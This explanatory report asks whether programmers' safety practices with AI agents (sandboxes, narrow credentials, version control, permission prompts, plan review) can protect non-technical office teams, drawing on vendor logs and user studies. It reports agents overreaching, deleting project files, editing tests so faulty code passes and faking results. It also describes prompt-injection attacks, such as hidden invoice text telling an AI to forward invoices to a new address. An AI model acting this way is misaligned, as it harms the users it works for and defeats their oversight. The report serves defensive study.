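# Can the safety practices of skilled early users of AI agents scale to non-technical teams?

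## What are agentic tools, and who uses them now?

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as editing files, sending email or running commands, whereas a chatbot mostly writes answers and leaves its user to act on them. Programmers were the first to adopt agents, from about 2025, and many already knew how to limit the damage from a faulty program. Vendors now sell much the same software to small businesses and to finance, legal and marketing teams, where hardly anyone programs or administers computers for a living. Whether the programmers' precautions can also protect these teams depends partly on what the tools do, how the teams adopted them and who uses them.

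The line between chatbot and agent is blurry. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), written by OpenAI staff and paid contractors, used the company's own data to study its agent, Codex. In one week of June 2026, 60.3% of exchanges with Codex used at least one outside tool, compared with 21.9% of exchanges with ChatGPT. So some people who think they are just chatting are already using something a bit like an agent.

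### One task, step by step

Suppose a bookkeeper at a small firm asks an agent to go through the month's supplier invoices in the accounts inbox, file each one, enter it in the ledger, and reply to suppliers' queries about payment. The agent's language model drafts a plan. It then picks one action, such as opening the oldest unread email, and the software around the model performs that action and returns the email's text and attachment. The model reads these and picks the next action, perhaps saving the attachment to the supplier's folder. Later actions might be adding a line to the ledger and drafting a reply. This repeats until the model treats the task as finished or stops to ask a question.

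Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers. Each instruction led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes over a hundred. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. The numbers would be different for an agent handling an accounts inbox, but the split would probably be similar. A bookkeeper would decide that invoices go in the ledger, and the agent would decide which of two suppliers named Harris sent an invoice with no letterhead.

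That decision can be a mistake. The agent might book the invoice to the wrong Harris, or mistake a payment reminder for a new invoice and enter the same debt twice. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a chatbot gives a poor answer when it misreads a request, whereas an agent can open files the user never meant to expose or permanently delete work.

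Overreach is different, because an agent can go beyond its task while being right about the facts. Suppose it deletes what look like duplicate entries in last year's ledger. Even if they were duplicates, the deletion is overreach, because the bookkeeper asked only for new entries and replies.

Another risk is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the agent will read. For example, a bookkeeper might receive a PDF invoice with a line of white text on a white background, telling any AI assistant that the supplier's bank details have changed and that it should forward the last three months of invoices to a new address. The bookkeeper sees an ordinary invoice, but the model receives her instruction and the hidden line as one stream of text and has no fully reliable way to tell which instructions are hers. Anthropic raised this risk in *Cowork* when it launched its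 office agent, along with the chance that the agent deletes files after misreading an instruction.

### Connectors, prompts, rules and sandboxes

To do the invoice task, the agent needs connectors, which give it access to other services, in this case the mailbox and the accounting software. What a connector lets the agent do matters more than which service it reaches. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, its connector for Microsoft 365 could only read and search until July 2026. It can now also draft and send email, change calendar events, and create and update files in shared storage, once an administrator has enabled these actions. A connector also tends to inherit its user's rights. Quartz (2026) reports Anthropic's assurance that employees who cannot open certain data in QuickBooks, a popular accounting program, cannot reach it through Claude either. That keeps a junior colleague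 out of the payroll, but a hidden instruction could still direct the agent to use anything the bookkeeper can open, which is a lot in an accounts department.

A permission prompt asks the user to allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it ("Send this reply to Harris Ltd?"). Anthropic's small-business product relies heavily on these prompts, and Anthropic promises that the user approves before anything "sends, posts, or pays". Sixty invoices and a dozen queries could require many approvals, so the bookkeeper may add an allow rule, a standing instruction that lets the agent take a type of action without asking. Using a rule to let the agent save files to the invoices folder carries little risk. Letting it send email would save her more clicks, but would also remove her only chance to notice that it was about to send three months of invoices to a strange address.

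A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. If the agent works in a sandbox that contains only the invoices folder, it cannot wipe the rest of her laptop, even if it badly misunderstands her. But the sandbox doesn't stop email sent through a connector, because the user has deliberately given the agent that access. Some agents can also operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Menow's *Claude peut cliquer dans vos logiciels*, a French article on that feature in Claude, notes that an agent working through an approved program can reach files outside the folders the user chose. Much office work consists of sending things to other people and changing shared records, so even a good sandbox leaves much of the risk in place.

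### From the command line to the accounts office

Anthropic previewed Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI released Codex two months later. Both began in the command line, where users type commands as text. Johnston and colleagues note that Codex at first ran only there. This interface kept out most office workers, and those who did use it could usually understand the commands an agent proposed to run.

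OpenClaw, released in November 2025, made agents easier to instruct but no safer. It is a free, open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. Ma and colleagues report that more than 370,000 accounts had starred it on GitHub by August 2026. Stars measure interest rather than use, and GitHub is a site where programmers share code. But once OpenClaw is running, a user who can send a WhatsApp message can instruct it.

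Anthropic built Claude Cowork for office work because programmers had started using Claude Code for "almost everything else", as the company put it. Cowork has the same foundations as Claude Code but a friendlier interface. Anthropic released it on 12 January 2026 as a preview for Mac users on the expensive Max plan, opened it to cheaper individual plans and to organisations within two weeks, and added a Windows version in February. The general release came on 9 April. At launch, Cowork ran on the user's computer inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer that serves as the sandbox) and could access only the folders the user chose. Since July it also runs on Anthropic's servers, so scheduled tasks run even when the user's laptop is shut.

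Claude for Small Business, which runs inside Cowork, followed on 13 May with 15 ready-made workflows for finance, sales, marketing and similar work. The invoice task is similar to one that Anthropic advertises. Its *Claude for small business* lists overdue invoices among the jobs an owner can set up once and run on a schedule. In Axios's *Anthropic wants small businesses to use Claude* (2026), Anthropic's Lina Ochman says the intended buyers include a 15-person heating and air-conditioning company and a 30-person landscaping company.

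OpenAI launched its equivalent, ChatGPT Work, on 9 July 2026 (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work for workplace automation*). The agent uses Codex technology and can work for hours on documents, spreadsheets and slides while the user follows its progress and approves key actions. The Decoder lists Gmail, Outlook, SharePoint, Slack and Salesforce among the services it connects to. Microsoft and Google compete for the same customers with Microsoft Copilot and Gemini for business. Adobe (2026) now offers its marketing agent inside both, as well as inside ChatGPT and Claude, so a marketing team may use Adobe's agent through another vendor's.

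The latest change may matter most for people who never chose to use an agent. Anthropic began merging Cowork with ordinary chat for individual subscribers in September 2026 and did the same for large organisations in October, according to its *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise* (2026). Every conversation now starts as a chat and moves into a sandbox in Anthropic's cloud when the task needs files or code. The merged version was off at first for existing enterprise customers and was due to be on by default from 16 November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Merges Claude Chat and Cowork for Enterprise Users* (2026). Unlike a programmer who opened Claude Code in 2025, a bookkeeper who types a question into Claude today may end up using an agent without having decided to.

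### How many people use agents

Far fewer people use agents than use AI. At the end of September 2026, OpenAI reported more than 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT and more than 35 million for Codex and ChatGPT Work together, according to Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). That is roughly three agent users for every hundred ChatGPT users. But agent use is growing very fast. Codex alone had about 5 million weekly users in early June, and the two products together had 10 million by 21 July. These are OpenAI's own counts of weekly users, not paying seats, as The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI's agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026), so they include people who tried an agent only once that week.

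It is harder to say how many of them work outside software. In June, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported that "knowledge workers" made up about 20% of Codex users, or around a million people, and were growing more than three times as fast as developers. If that share still held in September, it would mean about 7 million people. The true figure is probably higher, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work for this group between June and September. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) also reports that the number of non-developer users in organisations grew 189-fold between August 2025 and June 2026, though that multiple is so large mostly because there were few such users to begin with.

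It isn't clear that all of these people are non-technical, either. Johnston and colleagues sorted users by what they most often asked Codex to do, not by their jobs. According to Help Net Security's *Codex knowledge work expands into research, reports, and spreadsheets* (2026), 72% of the knowledge workers in OpenAI's data produce reports, spreadsheets and the like in a given week, and 46% write code. Some of those writing code are surely office workers doing technical work for the first time, but others are probably people in jobs like sales who were already good with computers.

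Data by job title give a clearer picture of who uses agents, and show more modest use. Among people whose employers already pay for ChatGPT, 17.3% used Codex at least once in the 28 days that Johnston and colleagues examined, compared with fewer than 1% of individual account holders. For the average legal worker at those employers, Codex produced 1.9% of the text they generated with ChatGPT and Codex, but it produced 17.6% of the text that legal workers generated as a group. Both figures can be true only if a few legal workers use Codex heavily and most hardly use it. Those few are also early adopters within their profession, so data on how well they do with agents may overstate how well their colleagues will do later.

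Anthropic's figures are similarly skewed. Among Claude Code users, the fastest-growing occupations outside software are management, sales and legal work, and writing and data analysis rose from about 10% to 20% of sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. But these managers and lawyers chose a tool made for programmers, so their success rates, which are close to those of software engineers, may not be typical of Cowork customers.

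Non-technical colleagues could adopt agents quickly. Inside OpenAI, departments such as legal and recruiting hardly used Codex in January 2026. By early April it produced about 20% of their AI-generated text, and within another month about 75%, during a company-wide push with training sessions. OpenAI is about as favourable a place for adoption as exists, as Johnston and colleagues acknowledge. Still, a department that adopts agents this quickly has very little time to learn safe habits by trial and error, as many programmers did.

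### Who would take the precautions?

For the early users' practices to scale, someone would have to carry them out in the accounts office. One candidate is the bookkeeper herself. Can she learn to keep the agent's access narrow, write allow rules that don't permit too much, and read the fortieth permission prompt as carefully as the fourth, and can she keep doing so on a busy afternoon at month-end?

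Or the vendor could build the precautions into the product, so she doesn't need to know they exist. Sandboxes already work this way, as does automated review, in which a second model checks each proposed action. But harm often depends on facts about the firm. For example, a change to a supplier's bank details looks the same to the software whether the supplier or a thief requested it.

An employer can take other precautions on her behalf by choosing which connectors may write and which may only read, backing up the ledger, and reviewing records of what the agent did. Anthropic's Microsoft 365 connector already requires an administrator's approval before anyone can use it to send email. At a bank, that administrator works in a department with a budget, but at the 15-person heating company it is probably the owner, who may also send the invoices.

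## What do skilled early users do to stay safe, and how consistently?

Programmers have long assumed that software will sometimes go wrong, so they try out unfamiliar programs on machines they wouldn't mind losing, keep old versions of their files, and give a program no more access than it needs. Most of their precautions with agents are these same habits. Offices have equivalents for nearly all of them, though often weaker ones.

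| Practice | Failure it mainly stops | What the user needs to know | Equivalent in office work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation: the agent runs in a container, a virtual machine or a spare computer | Damage to files and programs unrelated to the task | How to set up the separate machine and choose what it can reach | Good: the vendor's sandbox, or a folder of copies. Connectors reach past both |
| Narrow credentials: the agent's log-ins open only what the task needs | Misuse of other accounts and records | How each service divides up its permissions | Good, but an administrator usually has to create the account |
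| Version control and backups: earlier versions stay available | Permanent loss of overwritten or deleted work | How to restore a version, and which files have none | Good for documents, fair for ledgers, none for sent email |
| Allow and deny rules: some types of action always run, others never do | Harmful actions that the user can name in advance | What a permitted action could do indirectly | Fair: "read mail, never send it" is easier to get right than a rule about commands |
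| Plan review: the user approves a plan before work starts | A misunderstood or overly broad task | The work itself, more than the technology | Very good |
| Automated tests: a program checks the result | Wrong results that look finished | What a correct result is, and how to write a check for it | Fair for bookkeeping, poor for contracts and marketing copy |
| Separation: the agent never combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out | Theft of data by prompt injection | Which tools and connectors supply each ingredient | Poor: an inbox supplies all three |
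| Watching and interrupting | Mistakes that unfold slowly enough to stop | What normal progress looks like | Fair for short tasks, none for scheduled ones |

OpenClaw users give one another much the same advice. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) collected 543 security suggestions from Reddit comments about the agent. Besides isolation, narrow access and human approval, users recommended vetting add-ons before installing them and limiting the agent's network access. These suggestions don't show how often people follow them, and the researchers found only 162 security-relevant posts among more than 25,000.

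### Limiting what the agent can reach

A container isolates programs within a computer's operating system, while a virtual machine simulates a whole separate computer. The virtual machine is safer, because programs in a container share the core of the host's operating system and can sometimes escape through flaws in it. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) describes an elaborate set-up that uses a virtual machine unless the agent needs the graphics processor, in which case it uses a container. The agent can copy the user's code and edit the copy, but it can't write to the original. The set-up also blocks the agent from reaching other machines on the private network.

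Many OpenClaw users take a much simpler precaution and run the agent on a dedicated Mac mini or another spare machine, according to *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)* (2026). This takes no knowledge of virtual machines, and a small firm could do it with an old laptop. But it only helps if nobody signs the spare machine in to the firm's main email account and shared drive.

How much isolation programmers get by default depends on the product. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) compared six coding agents in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* and found that Codex and Cursor turned on a sandbox automatically. Users of Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot had to turn one on themselves, and OpenCode had no sandbox. Even Codex and Cursor offered to rerun a command outside the sandbox if it failed inside.

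The same researchers analysed 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that had damaged or leaked files, or had a flaw that could let this happen. In 41 of these reports, the sandbox was poorly suited to the work. Some sandboxes blocked legitimate work, and repeated offers to run without them pushed people to turn them off altogether. Other sandboxes stayed on, but the agent deleted project files inside them.

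A sandbox also doesn't restrict the accounts an agent can log in to, so careful programmers limit that access separately. Someone who wants an agent to look up billing records can create a key that only allows it to read those records. If the agent misreads the task, or follows an instruction hidden in a web page, the billing service will block it from doing anything else there. The equivalent in an office is a read-only login to the accounting software. Because connectors tend to inherit the permissions of whoever sets them up, a bookkeeper would usually need an administrator to create a second account with fewer permissions for the agent.

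Many programmers say they are strict about what agents can access. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to grant an agent read-only access than other kinds. Majorities said they would never give an agent administrator rights over their computer (56.1%), access to sensitive data (61.7%), or access to email and other personal information (58.9%).

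These programmers' limits are hard for office teams to adopt. An agent that handles supplier invoices needs both email and sensitive data, so a bookkeeper who adopted the limits could not use the product as Anthropic advertises it.

### Keeping three ingredients apart

Prompt injection needs its own precaution because an attacker can trick an agent into misusing even sensible access. In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to send information out. An attacker needs all three to steal data. They hide an instruction in the untrusted content telling the agent to send the private data out. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, even if the model would follow the instruction.

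Meta turned this into a design rule later that year, the "Rule of Two". Under the rule, an agent working without human supervision should have at most two of the three in a single session. Meta defined the outbound ingredient more broadly than Willison did, to include changing records. In the invoice task, if the agent drafts replies but the bookkeeper sends them, the agent loses an obvious way to leak old invoices. But it can still enter a false bank account in the ledger, and Meta's rule would require supervision for that too.

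Applying the rule takes more technical knowledge than stating it. An agent that can open web pages can also send data out by putting it in the address of a page it requests. A bookkeeper who turns off email sending but leaves web browsing on has therefore left a way for data to get out without knowing it. Separation is also harder for office workers than for programmers. A programmer can often give the agent a project with no private data in it, but an accounts inbox contains both strangers' attachments and confidential correspondence, and answering the strangers is part of the job.

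### Undoing damage and ruling it out

Most programmers keep their work in Git, a program that records successive versions of a project. The programmer saves a version before the agent starts. Afterwards she can see every line that changed and restore the saved version if she doesn't like the result. This makes many mistakes easy to undo, and it may be the main reason programmers felt able to experiment with agents so early.

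Zhong and colleagues point out, however, that Git doesn't cover files outside the project or files the user has told it to ignore, which are often the sensitive ones. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete. Among the reports of actual or demonstrated harm where the researchers could tell what happened next, 31% of the losses were easy to reverse, 29% took substantial effort, such as restoring a backup, and 40% were at least partly permanent. People are more likely to post about a disaster than a nuisance, so the true share of permanent losses is probably lower. But the reports came mostly from users of coding tools, who had better means of recovery than most offices.

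Office software keeps old versions of documents, often automatically. Ledgers are harder to restore because several people enter data at once, so going back to yesterday's version removes everything a colleague entered this morning along with the agent's errors. Backups also can't undo a sent email or make leaked data private again. Leaks accounted for 17% of the harm in the file-damage study.

Allow and deny rules are meant to prevent harm, but they are weaker than they look. In coding tools, they usually match a command's text rather than its effect, so a rule that blocks the standard delete command won't stop an agent from deleting the same file with a line of Python code. Zhong and colleagues found 52 reports in which a command filter failed because it couldn't detect what a command would do. In another 77, limits on the agent's built-in tools didn't apply to the command line, so an agent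 blocked from reading a file with those tools could still read it there.

Written instructions protect even less. An agent told never to delete anything will usually comply, but in 56 reports the model failed to follow such an instruction. In 28 of these, the software had dropped the instruction while condensing a long session.

Programmers who understand this put their limits in the software that runs the agent, which enforces them whatever the model does. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, recommends storing such limits in separate policy files and keeping a minimum in force even when the user has turned off all prompts. One agent, Hermes, keeps twelve prohibitions active in that mode. Office products can make it easier to tell an enforced limit from an instruction, because a connector without permission to send email cannot send it. But a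 bookkeeper could easily type "never email anyone without asking me" into the chat and believe she had the same protection.

### Checking the plan, the result and the work in progress

Of these practices, plan review carries over best to office work. Many agents can first study the task without changing anything and then propose a plan, which the user approves, edits or rejects. If an agent proposes to enter 60 invoices, file the attachments and remove duplicates from last year's ledger, a bookkeeper can see without any programming knowledge that she didn't ask it to remove duplicates, and she can judge the plan better than a programmer could.

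The agent can still depart from its plan, though. One interviewee in Salerno and colleagues' study approved an action, then watched the agent do something they hadn't expected. Plan review also does little to prevent prompt injection, because the agent writes the plan before it reads the instruction hidden in, for example, an invoice.

Automated tests check the finished work by running the new code and comparing its output with the right answer, so a programmer can often discover a mistake in seconds without reading the code. But the file-damage reports include agents that changed the tests so that faulty code would pass, and one that faked test results. So the tests need to be somewhere the agent can't edit them.

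Accountants have had checks like this for centuries. The bookkeeper can compare the total value of invoices received with the total entered in the ledger. This would reveal a missing or duplicated invoice, but not one booked to the wrong Harris, because the total would still be right. To catch that, she would need to compare her records with each supplier's statement, which takes longer. A lawyer reviewing a contract, or a marketer checking whether a claim about a product is fair, often has no quicker check than reading the whole thing.

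Finally, programmers watch the agent and stop it if it goes wrong. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents while the agents are working. To do this, they have to be present and able to follow what the agent is doing from its display. One interviewee had little idea what was happening when an agent started several others to work in parallel. Another found it hard to tell from the final result alone what an agent had done. An office worker may find it easier to follow each step as an agent processes invoices, but she can't interrupt a job that runs overnight while she is away.

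### Setting limits first, or answering questions later

Skilled users seem much happier with precautions they can set up once, such as isolation, narrow credentials and deny rules, than with permission prompts and live monitoring, which take effort for as long as the agent runs.

Ma and colleagues studied 73,093 Reddit posts in which people described using OpenClaw between January and April 2026. A language model classified each post by what its author cared about, which part of the agent was involved, and whether the author got what they wanted. In posts about how well the agent did its task, 67.7% of authors got what they wanted. The share was 29.4% in posts about supervising the agent and 10.7% in posts about exposure to risk.

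The posts help explain the gap. One user rented a small server for OpenClaw so that it couldn't reach their own files. Another had one standing rule for outgoing messages, "nothing sends without a human". Neither had to supervise every step. By contrast, another user complained that a Mac mini kept asking for permission to do things they had already told it to do, and thought this meant they had set something up wrong. Someone running the agent on a machine without a screen found that the approval requests never appeared.

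These figures count posts rather than people, so a few prolific posters could be counted many times. Users' satisfaction with a practice also doesn't show that it keeps them safe. The user with the rented server was pleased with the arrangement, but we don't know whether it ever prevented anything. Ma and colleagues say their data don't show that narrower access would have stopped an incident.

The study also suggests that non-technical users may struggle with this approach because they may not be able to set the limits beforehand. One user pointed out that OpenClaw's default configuration left its controls open to anyone who found the computer's internet address, and listed four changes needed to secure it. Of the six groups of concerns in the study, the one about who could use the agent at all had the lowest success rate, at 42.8%. One person asked, before installing anything, whether there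 was a version for "non-techie" people.

Even users who could set limits didn't always keep them. Some OpenClaw users who were pleased with the agent gave it more and more access, including one who was arranging a phone number and a debit card for it. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, only 50.5% of practitioners said they constrain what an agent can do before it starts. Respondents could choose several answers, and 52.3% said they check the result at the end, 40.2% let the agent run with little active monitoring, and 30.8% review changes step by step. Presumably many work differently on different days.

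### What the usage data show

Vendors' logs record what users did, whereas surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the most detailed figures, which suggest that experts don't carefully examine each request.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. By June 2026, 62% had either chosen "don't ask again" for commands or used bypass mode, in which the agent acts without prompts or automated review. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode.

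Nearly half of active command-line users (49.5%) had written an allow rule for commands, often an extremely broad one. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command outright, while another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever code it receives, so allowing Python in practice allows the agent to do almost anything. If both figures are shares of all users, which seems likely because they add up to 48%, then nearly everyone who wrote a rule hardly restricted the agent with it. If they are shares of the rule-writers, about half did this. Either way, many people who could write their own rules used them to remove a protection.

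Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making automated review the default in place of prompts, so it had a reason to pick numbers that make prompts look bad. I expect the counts are accurate, since they come directly from logs and settings files.

The main uncertainty is who the users are. Claude Code has grown so fast that many of them are newcomers, and careless newcomers might make users as a whole look careless even if a core of experts is careful.

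Experience seems to push the other way, however. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work, from the moment the agent starts until it finishes, asks something or has to stop.)

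### Careless habit or a better method?

One interpretation is that skilled users approve so many harmless permission requests that they stop reading them and eventually turn them off. Several of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees described this. One was quite concerned about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another said that with three hours to deliver something, they would read nothing and ship the code if it worked. In the survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful over time. The researchers suspect the real share is higher, since people tend to describe themselves favorably.

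Anthropic favours a different reading, in which experienced users supervise differently. Instead of approving each step, they let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. This would be a sensible use of limited attention, because reading the few requests that matter is safer than glancing at all of them.

The 97% approval rate doesn't show how well users review requests. If 3 in every 100 requests were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%, but so would someone who refused 3% at random and let nearly all the harmful ones through. Telling these reviewers apart requires knowing which requests were harmful, which is why Anthropic planted a dangerous command in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers.

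The rejection rate for plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they can push back when a question interests them. Many of those rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, since a programmer may reject a plan because it uses the wrong database or would take too long. Still, the figure suggests that people examine a proposal about their own work much more closely than a request to run one more command. That is encouraging for the bookkeeper, who wouldn't understand most commands but knows what should happen to an invoice.

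The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of monitoring than it first appears. A user who gets a prompt before each action can steer the agent by refusing. Once she turns the prompts off, interrupting is the main way left to steer, so interruptions should rise even if she is no more watchful. People's reasons for interrupting also look more like steering than preventing harm. In Anthropic's data, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping a dangerous action isn't among the five most common reasons, although some of the corrections may have stopped one. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input. Even experienced users interrupt only about 9% of turns.

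There is better evidence that skilled users pay closer attention when the risk is higher, at least when they have attention to spare. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at requests they didn't expect. Some interviewees paid less attention because they had put the agent in a sandbox, which is a good reason. So both readings are probably right about different people, and about the same people at different times. For example, someone who built a careful sandbox might still approve everything on their main computer a month later to meet a deadline.

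Zhong and colleagues found that 80 of the 290 file-damage reports involved automatic approval. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Another 31 reports involved prompts that didn't give the user enough information to judge the action, so reading them more carefully would not have helped much. For instance, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it means approving whatever code the script contains.

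The 80 reports make up about 28% of the total, but comparing that share with the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode doesn't show that the mode adds little risk. The reports cover 13 products over two years, some describe flaws that hadn't yet harmed anyone, and many authors may not have mentioned which mode they were using. The reports can show how harm happens, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens because nobody knows how many sessions went well in either mode.

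### What the logs leave out

Anthropic doesn't report how many bypass sessions ran inside a sandbox, which is the most important missing number. An agent in bypass mode can do very little damage on a disposable virtual machine with no passwords and a copy of the code, while an agent that asks before every action can do a great deal on a laptop signed in to the payroll system if its user approves the wrong request. Judged by the logs alone, the first user could look reckless and the second careful. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% said they were more willing to grant permissions in a controlled or isolated environment, so some bypass sessions were surely well protected. The survey doesn't show whether that was a tenth of the sessions or most of them.

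The 62% figure has a similar problem. It includes both people who clicked "don't ask again" once for a harmless command and people who have used bypass mode every day for a year. The published figures also don't show who had a recent backup, whose credentials were narrow, or whether the people who turned off approvals were the same people who interrupted more often. If they were different people, the evidence that users replace approvals with interruptions would be much weaker.

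Skilled users stay safe only partly by following good practices. They know the practices, and a substantial number set limits in advance, but few seem to keep up the ones that demand constant attention. Often they avoid harm because an agent's mistakes in their work are easy to catch and undo. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it, compare versions and review it before release, whereas checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort. A programmer who lets an agent run for an hour and then finds a mess can usually discard the work, but a bookkeeper may find that the agent has already emailed a supplier.

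## How often do people catch a harmful action by an agent?

Researchers can measure how well people review an agent's work by planting a harmful action and counting how many people catch it. Three experiments from 2026 did this and found catch rates from under 9% to almost 60%. Much of that spread probably comes from how the researchers set up the tests.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

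Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

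Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Automated review blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Both rates are above the roughly 3% of prompts that Claude Code users refuse in ordinary use, so the testers weren't refusing purely at random. But their attention seems to have faded. Automated review blocked the same share of dangerous commands early and late, which suggests that the later ones weren't harder to recognise.

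This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue so far, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the command appeared. If careless testers clicked faster and so got through more prompts, they would make up a larger share of those who saw the command late. The catch rate would then fall even if no tester became less attentive.

Testers caught few of the harmful commands that automated review missed. Automated review allowed 116 harmful commands, and testers refused only 6 of them, or about 5%, well below their overall catch rate. It also blocked 800 that testers approved. Having one of these testers check what the automated review allowed would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The numbers are small, but they give little reason to hope that people will catch what the software misses.

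It isn't clear how skilled the testers were. Anthropic's article calls them "professional testers", but a chart caption quoted by Simon Willison calls them "paid developers". They had little at stake because the code wasn't theirs, and they may have wanted to finish quickly. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual, and it's hard to say which effect was stronger.

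Anthropic was also testing its own product. Its article doesn't list the dangerous commands or give the number of harmless commands that automated review would have blocked in the same sessions. That number matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%. Willison (2026) accepts that constant approvals don't keep people safe, but notes that automated review still missed 11% of the commands. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

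### An assistant that does more than its user asked

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether 113 people in the United States who worked outside the software industry could stop an agent that did things they hadn't asked for, when it described those things in plain language. This test is more relevant to office workers than one that asks people to judge commands, which office workers rarely need to do.

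Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, which included sorting out an inbox, getting to the airport and finishing some travel plans. Eleven of the actions were necessary. The other seven were overreach:

- calling the airport to confirm the flight
- adding $12 travel insurance
- buying a $25 lounge pass
- permanently deleting an old work timesheet
- reading recent bank transactions
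- reading private messages
- posting publicly that the user was travelling.

Yan compared three ways of giving permission. One group of 34 people approved or denied every action. Another 44 had automated review, in which a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The remaining 35 first set their own rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

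The people who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, compared with 53.9% for those with automated review and 39.6% for those who wrote rules. The first group also allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions.

The automated review referred all seven overreach actions to the users, who approved 46% of those prompts. Yan's version could only allow an action or ask about it, whereas Anthropic's can block one. The 53.9% therefore measures how well the users reviewed, with 10 prompts instead of 18. Having fewer prompts didn't visibly help, though 18 may be too few to tire anyone.

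The rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they were still prompted for most decisions. They approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who decided on every action. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead among the rule-writers, users had explicitly approved 133, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

"Never" would have been a better rule than "ask" for private information, because the assistant had no legitimate reason to read any that day. Only 10 of the 35 people chose "never", while 23 chose "ask", which probably sounded like the cautious choice. However, they were writing a general rule without knowing what would happen that day.

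It's less clear why the rule-writers approved so much. People who chose "never" for a category didn't see prompts about it, so those who did may have been more permissive to begin with, but that can't be the whole explanation. For spending, 31 of the 35 chose "ask", and 19 of them bought the lounge pass. Even counting the other four as refusals, that is 54% of the rule-writers, compared with 32% of the people who decided on every action. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already done the careful part, but this can't be tested with Yan's data. The rule-writers didn't feel reliably more or less in control than anyone else.

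Some of these approvals were reasonable. Yan counted anything outside the assigned task as overreach, including a call to the airport that was harmless and might have been helpful. Of the people who decided on every action, 88% allowed the call. Excluding the call, they blocked 68% of the overreach.

But people also approved things they had just said they didn't want. Before the simulated day, Yan asked everyone about examples such as an assistant reading their private messages without being told to. Rule-writers who had answered "never" to an example later approved the matching action in 24 of 56 prompts. A few may have changed their minds for good reasons, but that seems unlikely to explain all 24 approvals.

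Those earlier questions also make the catch rates hard to apply to real offices, because participants learned from them, just before the test, that an assistant might do things they hadn't asked for. A bookkeeper gets no such hint, so she might well catch less. But she would be risking real money and records, so she might be more careful than someone paid $10 for an 11-minute simulation.

Yan worked alone and without an ethics board's review. Assignment to the groups was only partly random, because Yan randomly assigned the first 94 participants and then recruited more people only for the rule-writing group. The result was similar among those 94, though only 16 of them wrote rules. After correction for multiple comparisons, the rule-writers' disadvantage was statistically significant compared with the people who decided on every action, but not compared with those who had automated review.

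### A helpful agent working for an attacker

With a permission prompt, users at least know they have something to decide. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied whether people notice an attack when the agent just gives them finished work.

The researchers recruited 303 people online, and each used agents for three of nine tasks. The researchers had tampered with the documents, stored information or tools that the agents relied on. In a hiring task, hidden text in a CV inflated the candidate's qualifications. In a travel task, the agent added $10 to one company's fares so that a rival looked cheaper. An email agent followed instructions in a malicious message, sent personal information to the attacker and then deleted the evidence.

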